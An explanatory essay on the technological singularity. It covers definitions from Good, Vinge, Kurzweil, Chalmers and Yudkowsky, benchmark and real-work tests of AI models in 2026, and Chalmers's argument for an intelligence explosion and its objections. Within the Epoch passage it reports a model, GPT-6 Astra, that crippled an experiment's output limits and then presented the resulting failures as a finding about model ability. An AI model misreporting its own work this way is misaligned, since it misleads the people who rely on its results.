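# The technological singularity: whether it is one point, whether it can be predicted, and whether enhanced humans could survive it

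## What do people mean by "the singularity"?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which intelligence rises rapidly far above human levels, because intelligent systems design more intelligent systems, which design still better ones. The philosopher David Chalmers defines it in nearly these words in *The Singularity: A Reply*, and this is probably the best-known version. Many people use the word more loosely, for any period of technological change too fast to follow, and a few use it more strictly, for a moment when some measure of progress becomes infinite.

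The difference matters when people ask whether the singularity has happened yet. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the world was already in it, and described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. How well those two remarks fit together depends on which meaning of "singularity" is used.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The idea is older than the name. In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection of essays for and against the idea, the computer scientist Amnon Eden and colleagues trace it to the philosopher Hegel, who in 1807 described human culture as ascending towards absolute knowledge. They think the American writer Henry Adams, a century later, was probably the first to describe a technological singularity. In 1904 Adams proposed a law of acceleration, using coal consumption to measure technological progress. In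 1909 he drew history as a curve that climbs towards a vertical line, and his formulas put the culmination at about 2025.

The word comes from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. The remark doesn't mention thinking machines. Vernor Vinge quotes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and comments that von Neumann still seems to have had ordinary progress in mind.

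The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though many writers date it to 1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good defined it as a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, though later writers often omit this condition when they quote the passage.

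Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word to machine intelligence. The earliest printed use in SF Dictionary's *Singularity* is Vinge's column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine, which compares the coming of greater-than-human intelligence to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge was worried partly as a writer, believing that a novelist could no longer set an intelligible story more than a century ahead without including a nuclear war to hold back progress. Ten years later, at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said it would be surprising if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge saw superhuman minds as the essence of the singularity, and thought that without them accelerating technology would bring only a glut of riches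 that nobody properly absorbed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to its largest audience with the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, placed the singularity at around 2045 and called it, as Eden and colleagues report, a "rupture in the fabric of human history". The argument rests on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, which Anders Sandberg explains in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Each stage of an evolutionary process supplies better methods for the next, so progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, so the exponential growth rate itself rises.

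### Three senses and three schools

By 2005, people were using "singularity" to mean acceleration, a feedback loop or a limit to foresight. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) distinguishes loose, moderate and strict senses of the word. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. The moderate sense, which Chalmers considers the core one, refers to an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence both go to infinity.

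The strict sense also requires a speed explosion. Suppose that AI designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and that they run on those computers. Each doubling then takes half as much calendar time as the one before (two years, one year, six months, and so on), so the whole endless series fits into four years. Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion don't entail each other, since machines might become cleverer without becoming faster, or the reverse. He also accepts that known physics would stop the series well short of infinity.

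Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had instead sorted people into three schools of thought in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. The last column of the table below matches the schools with Chalmers's senses.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Nearest sense in Chalmers |
|---|---|---|---|
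| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than past experience suggests | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision | Loose (the fast change) |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than any human will make a future that differs in kind from the past | Only an equally smart mind could know what such minds will do, so nobody can predict the future after them | Loose (the unpredictable results) |
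| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make minds smarter still | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges to superhuman levels | Moderate |

The loose sense blends two schools, and no school goes as far as the strict sense. Even the runaway process Yudkowsky describes, which works like a chain reaction in uranium, ends at physical limits.

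The three core claims can all be true, and Yudkowsky holds that they support one another, but none depends on the others. Technology could keep accelerating for a century through human work alone. One superhuman machine could make the future very strange without building a better machine. Good's loop could start after decades of slow progress.

The strong claims do conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extrapolates Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict what the world will be like in 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, the event-horizon school holds that the world of 2099 can't be predicted. The forecaster also assumes that research will continue at a human pace, but on the intelligence-explosion view it will have sped up long before 2099.

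This conflict starts only once smarter-than-human minds exist, so Vinge could use hardware trends to predict a range of dates for their arrival and still call everything afterwards unknowable. Kurzweil can't avoid the conflict as easily. He expects human-level AI by about 2030 and the singularity some fifteen years later, so his smooth curve has to continue through a period when machines at least match people. The conflict between the event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools looks milder than Yudkowsky suggests, because someone can predict that intelligence will rise until it reaches physical limits while knowing very little about what such capable minds will choose to do.

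Almost nobody defends the strict sense as a literal forecast, but it avoids disputes about where the threshold lies. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) contrasts a weak singularity, at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, with a strong one, at which it approaches infinity in finite time. People can disagree about what counts as exceeding human intelligence, but a quantity that goes to infinity passes every level anyone could propose. However, the strong definition doesn't fit what most believers expect. Toby Walsh observes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which remains finite at every date. Sandberg found few people, if any, who think infinite progress plausible.

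### What counts as a singularity claim

Actual usage is wider than three senses. Sandberg lists nine meanings. Besides accelerating change, the intelligence explosion, the prediction horizon and infinite progress, the list has:

- technology that speeds up its own development
- the plain emergence of superintelligence, by whatever means
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation, such as posthumans or AI succeeding humanity
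- a crisis that growing complexity and interconnection bring on
- an inflexion point, where growth on an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and begins to slow down

Some people use "singularity" to mean an inflexion point, while others use it to mean infinite progress, which is the opposite forecast. Sandberg also finds that writers disagree about whether the change would happen in one small group or across the whole economy, whether it would run on the timescale of computers or of history, and whether it is an event at all.

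Because usage varies so much, Eden and colleagues ask whether the notion is coherent. They conclude that acceleration and discontinuity are common to all accounts of the singularity in the literature and distinguish them from other writing. The philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the hypothesis, spells this out as three requirements in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Anyone claiming that a singularity will happen has to specify a quantity, say that its growth will accelerate, and say that the accelerated growth will lead to a break in human history. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden (2016) adds superintelligence as a separate component, arguing that the earlier definition had only implied it.

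The test excludes a model sketched by Sandberg, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. Machines overtake people on a definite date, but nothing accelerates, so this is not a singularity in Eden's sense. The physicist Eric Chaisson's view also fails the test. According to Eden, Chaisson accepts acceleration and the coming of superintelligence but denies that there will be a discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale this step would matter no more than earlier rises in complexity. Altman's exponential with no tipping point is a borderline case. It passes only if the whole period counts as the discontinuity, which Eden and colleagues allow, since they accept discontinuities that last anywhere from hours to years.

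"Accelerating" is also ambiguous. If intelligence goes from 1 unit to 2 and then to 4, each step adds more than the one before, but the percentage growth rate stays the same because each step is a doubling. As Thorstad explains, exponential growth accelerates only when measured in units added. Exponential growth can also be slow. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold; if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most writers on the intelligence explosion therefore assume faster than exponential growth.

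Two claims can pass the test and still describe different events, because people can choose which quantity to use. Good used intelligence, Kurzweil used computations per second per dollar, and the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler used the total output of goods and services. These quantities might not break upwards in the same decade, and a break in one might not cause a break in the others.

### Levels of intelligence and routes to them

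In its core sense, the singularity concerns intelligence, and Chalmers distinguishes three levels of it. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Superintelligence, which Chalmers also calls AI++, is far more intelligent still, say as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

These definitions assume that intelligence exists and can be compared across very different systems. Chalmers adopts this as a simplifying assumption and admits that people may reject it. The definitions depend only on behaviour, so a machine could be superintelligent whether or not it is conscious. Speed alone does not make a mind superintelligent. Vinge gives the example of a dog's mind run at enormous speed, which would be unlikely to produce any human insight even after a thousand years of canine experience.

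Machines are not the only candidates for minds above today's human level. The main enhancement routes, meaning ways of raising intelligence beyond that level, are these:

- With artificial intelligence, engineers build a thinking system that need not copy any particular brain.
- With genetic selection, prospective parents choose among embryos on the basis of DNA variants that go with higher intelligence.
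- With brain implants, surgeons connect a living brain directly to a computer.
- With brain emulation, researchers simulate a particular brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour.

Vinge's 1993 list also included large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users. Vinge called the routes that build on human minds intelligence amplification, and thought them very likely easier than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Vinge had also hoped to find them clearly safer, but did not. Eden regards AI and amplification as two different singularities that share a name. The AI singularity is usually described as a threat to human existence, and the amplification singularity as humanity's triumph over ageing and disease. Eden blames much of the confusion in public debate on people who mix them up.

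### One threshold, one date, one destination

People who speak of "the" singularity imply that there is a single point to reach. Whether there is depends on three questions.

The decisive change may not happen at a single threshold of ability. Chalmers's grades give three candidates, and his argument allows for decades between one grade and the next.

Even if "the singularity" meant only the intelligence explosion, it might not have a single date. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes an explosion that AI could drive by improving software alone from one that also requires AI to improve chip technology, and from one that requires it to improve chip production as well. Training a new model takes far less time than building a chip factory, so these explosions could come years apart.

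The paths to the singularity may not all lead to the same place. An AI system, an emulated brain, a person with an implant and a child born through embryo selection start from very different places. They might all reach the same level of intelligence and still be different kinds of mind, or some might never reach it.

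## Is there a single moment at which AI exceeds human intelligence?

AI can overtake human intelligence at a single moment only if minds can be ranked, so that any machine is above, below or equal to any person. Ranking is easy if intelligence is one quantity, like height. If it is a collection of separate abilities, one mind clearly ranks above another only when it is at least as good at everything and better at something. A machine that proves theorems better than any mathematician but designs worse logos than an average designer ranks neither above nor below people.

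In that case AI overtakes people over a period of time. The period begins when machines first beat people at some mental task, which happened with arithmetic long ago, and ends when people are no longer better at anything. By late 2026 AI had outdone human mathematicians on at least one of their most famous problems, but the best model still failed more than half of the freelance projects in a test of ordinary paid work.

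### Why one number may not be enough

Many researchers accept a single measure of general intelligence in people, usually called g, which correlates with many different mental capacities. Chalmers describes several ways to doubt that this helps with machines. One could deny that intelligence is a single thing even in people, or accept that it is in people but doubt that this extends to other systems. A narrower doubt is that abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in machines.

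The evidence from 2026 mostly supports this narrower doubt. A person who can solve extremely hard technical problems can usually also work out what a colleague is asking for. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at solving such problems but bad at working out what it is being asked for. He sums it up as very high intelligence with very low wisdom. Chalmers raised this possibility in 2010, noting that a measure of intelligence might correlate well with the capacity to calculate but less well with the capacity for wisdom.

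Even the ranking of AI models against one another depends on the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an overall index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. If two language models built in broadly similar ways can't be ranked the same way across subjects, there is little reason to expect that a language model and a person can be.

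The AI researcher François Chollet makes a different objection. He defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, so counting skills doesn't measure it. Suppose one student reaches a mark of 90 after a thousand hours of practice and another reaches 80 after ten hours. By Chollet's definition, the second student is more intelligent despite having less skill. A model's enormous stock of skills might similarly result from an enormous amount of training.

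Critics of AI can't safely rely on Chollet's definition, though. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tests how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9%, and in it the foundation's Greg Kamradt adds that the model beat the human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of the levels. MindStudio, a software company, reports that this run used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, and that the ARC Prize team does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence. The test is also narrower than Chollet's definition, which takes account of the experience a system brings to a task. Counting moves inside a game leaves out everything the model learned in training. AI has matched people on the narrower measure, but whether it has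 done so on the full one depends on how one compares a model's training with a human childhood.

### Chalmers's reply: an explosion without intelligence

Chalmers argues that the case for an intelligence explosion doesn't require a general notion of intelligence. It requires only a capacity G that amplifies itself, the ability to build systems with more G than people have, and a capacity H that people care about and rises with G. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a possible G, and some specific reasoning ability as a possible H.

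The argument uses two relations between capacities, and both apply within some class of systems:

- G strictly tracks H if, whenever system a has more G than system b, the ratio H(a)/H(b) is at least as large as G(a)/G(b). A 20% gain in G then always brings at least a 20% gain in H.
- G loosely tracks H if, for every level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H. H can lag a long way behind, as long as enough G eventually raises it.

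G′ is the ability to create systems with G, measured by the highest level of G in anything a system could build. G is self-amplifying, starting from people, if people can build something with more G than they have, and if G strictly tracks G′ in the series of ever better systems that follows. Chalmers concludes that a self-amplifying G will explode unless something, such as a war or a ban, stops these systems from using their abilities. If G also loosely tracks H, H will explode too.

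Suppose, for illustration, that G is programming ability, that people score 100, and that the best programming machine they can build scores 120. The machine has 1.2 times as much G as people, so by strict tracking it has at least 1.2 times as much G′ and can build a machine that scores at least 144. After n generations, G is at least 100 × 1.2ⁿ, which exceeds 100 times the human score by the 26th generation.

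Suppose people also score 100 at judging which experiments are worth running and at designing things a client will accept. Suppose a machine scores 5 times the square root of G on the first ability and 2 times the square root of G on the second. Quadrupling G only doubles either score, so the tracking is loose, not strict. If each machine builds exactly the minimum that strict tracking allows, the scores are as follows.

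| Generation | Programming (G) | Judging experiments | Designing for a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 55 | 22 |
| 8 | 430 | 104 | 41 |
| 18 | 2,662 | 258 | 103 |
| 26 | 11,448 | 535 | 214 |

All three abilities grow without limit, so the explosion still happens even if intelligence is not one quantity. But there is no single moment at which machines overtake people. Machines pass people at programming in generation 1, at judging experiments in generation 8 and at design in generation 18, and nothing in the argument makes one of these the real crossing. Rescaling a column would change how steep its growth looks, but not the generation at which machines first beat people at that ability.

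The spread matters more the longer each generation of AI takes. If a generation takes a week, the first and last of these crossings are 17 weeks apart, and historians might reasonably call that one event. If a generation takes a year, people live for 17 years with machines that are far better than them at programming but worse at design.

Chalmers also shows that the premises can be weaker. The tracking only has to hold for some type of system that people can build and that can build more of its own type, and only for enough generations to take G and H far beyond human levels. It is also enough for G to track the ability to create systems with H, rather than H itself. Chalmers uses happiness as an example. Being a good designer doesn't make a system happy, but a good enough designer might be able to create happy systems.

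None of this guarantees H. If the design score in the example levelled off at 80, programming ability could explode while people remained the better designers. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He leaves open how strong the correlations are, but suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make the explosion interesting.

It may be harder to find a G that is a single ability. Building a better AI system takes both good code and good choices about which experiments to run, and a model can be strong at coding but weak at choosing experiments. Chalmers allows for two capacities that amplify each other, but then the loop needs both, and the weaker one could hold it back.

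Economists' growth models avoid the measurement problem in a similar way. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that a recent model by Tom Davidson and colleagues tracks the computational efficiency of AI instead of its intelligence. The model therefore describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, but Ord notes that it does not describe the intelligence explosion itself.

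### What the tests of late 2026 show

Mathematics gives the strongest case that AI has passed some human limit. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. Generations of the best mathematicians had failed to prove it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Because Alpöge took part, the result doesn't cleanly separate what a machine can do alone from what a person and a machine can do together, but it is hard to think of a greater achievement in mathematics.

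The results are different for ordinary office work. Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got about the same context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

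In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of those standards on average. They count this as a failure because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard, not even the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own benchmark index.

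This result is biased against the models. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models will keep falling short on those that remain, however much of the work they have taken over. The test is therefore better evidence of where models are still weak than of how much of the job they can do. Models were weak at open-ended tasks that call for judgement, while the leading ones did much better at well-defined coding and data analysis.

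*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It consists of 240 freelance projects, collected mostly from workers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as satisfying the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

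The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges instead of human graders, but the AI judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. Judging such work properly requires opening the files in professional software and inspecting them, which is among the things current models do worst. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but the 3D model it made was flawed.

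It isn't obvious what score on this index would mean that AI had overtaken people. A second freelancer would probably not match the first on every project, so an AI as good as a typical professional should score somewhere below 100%. The projects also span 23 categories of work, and no single freelancer is a competent architect, animator, sound engineer and data analyst, so one person given all 240 projects might well score below 41.3%. Fable 5.2 may already beat any individual human across the whole collection while losing to the relevant specialist on most projects, and "more intelligent than any human" could refer to either comparison.

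Mazeika and colleagues also excluded physical labour, projects that need interaction with other people and anything that evaluators couldn't easily judge on a web platform. People could still be better at those things even if an AI got a perfect score on the index.

### Defining the threshold by a score

Some researchers have tried to settle the question by agreeing in advance on a test score that would mark a threshold, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a set of tests covering ten areas of human cognition, weighted equally, in which 100% represents the ability of a well-educated adult. An AI that scored 100% would be human-level in Chalmers's terms, but still well short of exceeding the most intelligent human.

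An average can hide a missing ability. One system might score 60% in each of the ten areas, and another might score 100% in six and zero in four. Both average 60%, though the second might be unable to remember anything from one day to the next. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is still 60% for the first system but zero for the second.

The choice of scoring rule makes a large difference. In figures that a reader posted under Hong and colleagues' article, GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scores 57–58% on the ten-area battery, but only about 24% under a rule that marks down uneven profiles. Under both rules, only a system with no weak areas gets a full score, but how close a model is to that score, and when it passes a lower threshold such as 90%, depend on the rule.

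The business professor Ethan Mollick uses a looser, non-numerical definition. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. He tried Fable 5.2 on tasks ranging from turning a small keyboard into a games console to planning a business, and judged it "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Since the definition requires matching only "most" experts at "most" tasks, a system could meet it despite serious gaps, long before it reached 100% on the ten-area battery.

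### Has it already happened?

In January 2026 Elon Musk posted on X that humanity had entered the singularity and that "2026 is the year of Singularity". The opinion site Fair Observer, which quotes the post, takes the word to mean the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself faster than people can understand or control. It isn't clear from the quoted words whether Musk meant that. If he did, the first part of his claim, that AI has surpassed human intelligence, is false under any definition that requires AI to be better than humans at everything.

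Sam Altman's similar remark that summer is a weaker claim than it seems. An analysis on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg places it under the broadest meaning of "singularity", a period of compounding progress. Altman had also forecast in 2025 that AI would surpass human intelligence in all fields by 2030. The two statements are consistent only because he uses "singularity" for the period leading up to that moment rather than for the moment itself. Vesti.bg also notes that Altman runs a company that sells AI systems, which gives him a reason to favour the grander label.

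Other OpenAI staff have made claims about ability instead. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, summed up company president Greg Brockman's message as AGI being here. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". Brown's claim is much easier to defend because it doesn't require ranking AI against humans on overall intelligence.

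Most people who deny that the singularity has arrived think it requires more than ability. Vesti.bg counts Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI, among them. Its analysis applies a demanding version of Good's loop, in which AI would do most of the research cycle while the human share kept shrinking, the gains would carry over into many fields, and each generation would help build a much stronger successor on an ever shorter schedule. It concludes that no existing benchmark shows such a process. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects robots' hands to remain less dexterous than human ones until after 2036. If physical skill counts as part of intelligence, then on his forecast AI is at least a decade away from passing humans in the last remaining area.

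Part of this disagreement is only about the word, since Altman can accept that AI still falls short of people in some fields, and a sceptic can accept that progress is compounding. But Naam disputes the facts, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show far less ability than the leading forecasts and benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. Naam says benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. The difference between Epoch's index and its staff-work test fits that argument. But on the Remote Labor Index, where people grade real projects, the best automation rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, which counts against treating the gap as permanent.

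## Would AI above human level lead to an intelligence explosion?

AI above human level would lead to an intelligence explosion if each generation could build a successor that was better by roughly the same percentage, and if this continued for dozens of generations. Nobody has shown whether this will happen. By late 2026 AI was speeding up AI research in at least one company, but that doesn't show that the gains will keep producing further gains.

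I. J. Good stated the argument in a few sentences. Chalmers restated it as an argument with three premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers's equivalence premise is that there will be human-level AI. His extension premise is that human-level AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any human (AI+), and his amplification premise is that AI+ will lead to superintelligence. He allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step, which is slower than most people who write about the singularity expect.

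Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Even with this condition, one of the premises would be false if machines tried to design better successors and couldn't, because that inability would not count as a defeater.

Chalmers's main argument for human-level AI is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. He also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers who can plan ahead should produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Only creatures that have evolved intelligence can wonder how it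 happened, so people would find themselves here even if evolution had needed extraordinary luck. In 2012 Chalmers accepted that such doubts made the evolutionary argument secondary. He had written in 2010 that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him. The uneven results of 2026 don't settle whether AI has already reached human level, but they make it hard to argue that it is centuries away.

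Whether the extension premise holds depends on how engineers reach human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't obviously extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading models come from machine learning, so a critic of this premise would have to believe that progress will stall at about the human level. There is no obvious reason why it should, and in parts of mathematics progress has already continued past that level.

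The amplification premise is Good's loop, which Chalmers sets out as a mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ AI₁, and call its creator, which may be a team of people, AI₀. Let δ be the ratio between their levels of intelligence, so that δ is 1.1 if AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than AI₀. The argument then has three steps:

1. If there is any AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Whenever AIₙ exists, it will, absent defeaters, create an AIₙ₊₁ that is at least δ times as intelligent as itself.
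3. If the sequence AI₁, AI₂, AI₃ and so on never ends, it eventually reaches superintelligence.

Step 1 is true by definition. Step 3 holds because repeatedly multiplying by a fixed number above 1 eventually passes any target. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the increases might shrink exponentially, so that the sequence approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that the definition of the sequence rules this out, because it requires every increase to be at least δ. Chalmers is right about the logic, but McDermott can still deny step 2.

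### The proportionality thesis

Step 2 depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which says that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people score 100 on some scale of intelligence and build a machine that scores 110. If the thesis holds, each generation of machines can build a successor that scores at least 10% higher, so machines reach superintelligence, defined here as 100 times the human score, by the 49th generation.

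Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Machines would then keep improving forever but never score more than about 121. The table compares these two cases with one in between, in which each percentage gain is 98% of the one before (10%, 9.8%, 9.6% and so on).

| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain shrinks slowly | Gain halves each time |
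|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 121 | 116 |
| 10 | 259 | 240 | 121 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 2,087 | 121 |
| Final level | No limit | About 13,150 | 121 |

In the middle column the proportionality thesis is false, yet the machines still pass 100 times the human score in the 144th generation. If each gain were 97% of the one before instead of 98%, they would level off at only about 26 times the human score. So a critic can't refute the argument just by showing that returns diminish. The outcome depends on how fast they diminish, and the deciding difference can be too small for anyone to measure over two or three generations.

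The table also leaves out time. If each generation took a year, even a steady 10% gain per generation would take almost half a century to reach superintelligence. Chalmers gets a shorter time by also assuming that later machines will run on much faster hardware than the human brain.

His evidence for the thesis is thin. He suggests that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%, and points out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person determined whether they could design a computer or nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad also thinks it confuses intelligence with design ability, because many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. It is also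 unclear whether the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves.

Thorstad has the better argument here, because the example shows at most that returns can be high at the start, which few sceptics deny. Chalmers said in 2012 that he had no knockdown argument that superintelligence is possible. He thought the case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it.

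Chalmers describes a response from a teacher in a Berkeley audience, who noticed that Good's argument also seems to work for teaching. A "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher could train even better teachers, and the result would be a teaching explosion. Few people expect one. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains have limited capacity. AI designers can change the system that does the learning as well as what it learns, which is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. But this difference has to be established separately, because Good's reasoning alone would prove the teaching explosion too.

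### What could stop the loop

Chalmers groups the ways an explosion might fail into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. With a correlation obstacle, one ability could explode without the others people care about.

Structural obstacles would prevent the loop from amplifying intelligence. Intelligence might have an upper limit near the human level, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or each improvement might lead to a smaller one. Chalmers thinks the upper limit is unlikely, since it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the best possible mind. Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine from a more powerful mathematical class of computers. Chalmers answered that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so a machine in that class could still be much more intelligent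 than Einstein.

Step-by-step improvement might also get stuck at a design that no small change would improve, even though much better designs exist. Chalmers replies that designers can also make large changes to reach a very different design. He adds that even if the algorithms were close to their limit, much of the gain could come from running more AIs at higher speeds. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It might not be superintelligent by his definition, but the practical difference would be small.

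The defeaters, or manifestation obstacles, include disasters and shortages of resources. Chalmers concedes that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or something else they need. He considers motivation the most likely defeater. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might decline to create successors, perhaps because they realise it isn't in their interests. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy agreed, in a discussion with Chalmers, that the US government would not prevent such research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first.

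The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in frontier AI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Such a call could prevent an intelligence explosion only if companies actually did less frontier AI development, and they have strong commercial reasons not to.

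### Will the gains run out?

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. Thorstad disputes only the claim about growth, and gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence could grow fast enough for long enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

The most general objection concerns the burden of proof. Thorstad argues that sustained exponential or faster growth over several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, so its defenders need strong evidence and can't rely on the fact that physics permits it. This is reasonable, but some versions of the claim are more extraordinary than others. A hundredfold rise over thirty years, which would satisfy Chalmers, requires growth of about 17% a year. By Thorstad's own figures, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 millionfold in fifty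 years. A hundredfold rise in intelligence within a few months would need much better evidence than one over thirty years.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator; by the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold. Using AI to do the research doesn't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher.

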